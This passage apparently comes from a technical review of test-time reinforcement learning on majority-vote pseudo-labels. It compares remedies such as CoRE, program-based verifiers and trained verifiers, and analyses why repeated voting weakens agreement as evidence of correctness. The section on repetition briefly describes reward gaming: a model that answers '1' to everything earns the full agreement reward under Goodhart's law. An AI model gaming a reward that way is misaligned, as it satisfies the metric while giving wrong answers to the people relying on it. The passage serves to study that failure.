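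This can be consistent with the losses that Lin and colleagues found, because the two experiments trained differently. Wilson and colleagues drew large batches from tens of thousands of problems and stopped after 20 steps. Test-time reinforcement learning repeats a small set of questions, so the same wrong label can push the model in the same direction many times. Wilson and colleagues expect label errors to add up when questions repeat, and when many questions elicit the same misconception. Over the nine steps they checked, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying only how often the questions repeat.

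### Remedies with and without an outside check

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in voted labels into two parts. The first is sampling error, which makes the vote differ from the model's true mode, its most probable answer. The second is that the mode itself may be wrong, which in general nobody can detect without outside supervision, so their method addresses only sampling error. Remedies that use only the model's samples can slow its convergence on a wrong answer or exploit some other clue, but they can't check whether the answer is correct.

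Lin and colleagues' remedy slows the takeover. It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has taken over after competing with others. It raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks by 2.1 to 5.1 points compared with plain vote training. With Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong and adding negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), how often the model gives an answer remains central to most such methods.

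Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, try to let a right minority win. Their method links responses that have the same answer, with stronger links when the reasoning is similar and the model gave the text a higher probability. It then picks the group whose members support each other most. Without the probabilities, a right group of n responses beats a larger wrong group of m only if

c_right > c_wrong · (m − 1)/(n − 1),

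where c is the strength of the links within a group. For 8 right responses against 24 wrong ones, the right group's links have to be 3.3 times as strong. The formula for similarity makes this impossible, since it keeps every link between about 0.55 and 1, so no group's links can be more than 1.8 times as strong as another's. (This limit follows from their definitions.) Only the model's confidence can close the gap. Mehrish and Vascon estimate that right responses were confident enough to lower the requirement from 3.3 to just under 1.

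On average over seven models and six test sets, the method gained 21.7 points over the untrained model, compared with 20.4 for plain vote training. It beat vote training in 27 of the 42 comparisons, lost in 13 and tied in two. On the full MATH-500 benchmark, it did worse than vote training for six of the seven models. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the method can't help if the model is more confident in its wrong answers. Training could also make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to correctness, because rewarding a wrong answer raises the probability of the text that leads to it.

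Liao and colleagues use a second language model to check each response before the vote. It translates the response into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the output with the response's answer. A response that passes gets five votes instead of one, and the answer with the most votes becomes the label. This beat plain vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. Using 16 checked responses per question also gave better results than using 64 unchecked ones, with 60% fewer tokens.

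The smallest verifier in regular use judged responses correctly only 73.2% of the time, and giving extra weight to responses that passed the check worked better than counting only those responses. The program is based on the response, so it can catch an arithmetic slip like 3 × 12 = 38 but may repeat a misreading of the problem, such as leaving out Maya's brother.

The clearest case for an outside check comes from logic puzzles in which each of two characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Before this training, the model solved 52.1% of them. Training on plain votes lowered this to 48.6%, but when Liao and colleagues had a logic solver check the answers, training raised it to 78.5%. A solver can settle such a puzzle once it has been translated correctly, but word problems are harder to translate.

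Shen and colleagues instead train a verifier on a limited set of questions with known answers, separate from the model's own training questions. The verifier checks the most common answer, then the second most common if it rejects the first. If it rejects both, the question gets no label in that round. On 92,160 responses from one training run, this gave 73.1% fewer false positives than plain majority voting, but it also withheld rewards from more correct responses. On AMC problems, Qwen3 1.7B reached 59.4% with this method and 56.1% with plain voting, which closed 38.5% of the gap to training with real answers. The method beat plain vote training in all nine configurations tested.

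On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, outside checks and cleverer voting have given gains of similar size, usually a few points over plain voting. The experiments use different models and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Methods that use a verifier would improve with a better one, but methods that rely on the samples alone can't overcome an error that the model makes consistently and confidently.

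### What repetition changes

A model that answered "1" to every question would earn the full agreement reward, even when it was wrong, because every response would match the majority answer. Voting alone doesn't change the model, but training makes agreement a target and so exposes it to Goodhart's law. Wilson and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a model's own agreement or confidence first improved the model and then made it collapse.

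In the toy update, repeated voting on one isolated question only drives the original most common answer to a probability close to 1, however many rounds are run. One very large vote would give the same result, with the same 1.15 bits of optimization. Training can exceed this limit when questions share weights, because updates for other questions can turn an answer the model rarely gave into its most common one, which the next vote then reinforces. This can repair a wrong majority, as it did for 13 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, but the reward does not distinguish a repair from a new mistake.

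Repeated training on votes also makes agreement less useful as a warning. Of the 100 invented questions from the discussion of Bayes' rule, 70 have a dominant right answer, 10 have a dominant wrong answer, and 20 have ten equally likely answers, one of them right. The example here assumes that training continues until each question settles on one answer, that the questions don't affect each other, and that each of the 20 scattered questions settles on one of its ten answers by chance.

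| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 66% | 72% |
| Questions with at least eight matching answers in ten | about 74 | 100 |
| Chance that the agreed answer is right | 87.5% | 72% |

The trained model is more accurate, but its sampled answers now match on every question, including the 28 it gets wrong. Ten matching answers from the trained model are therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than eight from the original.
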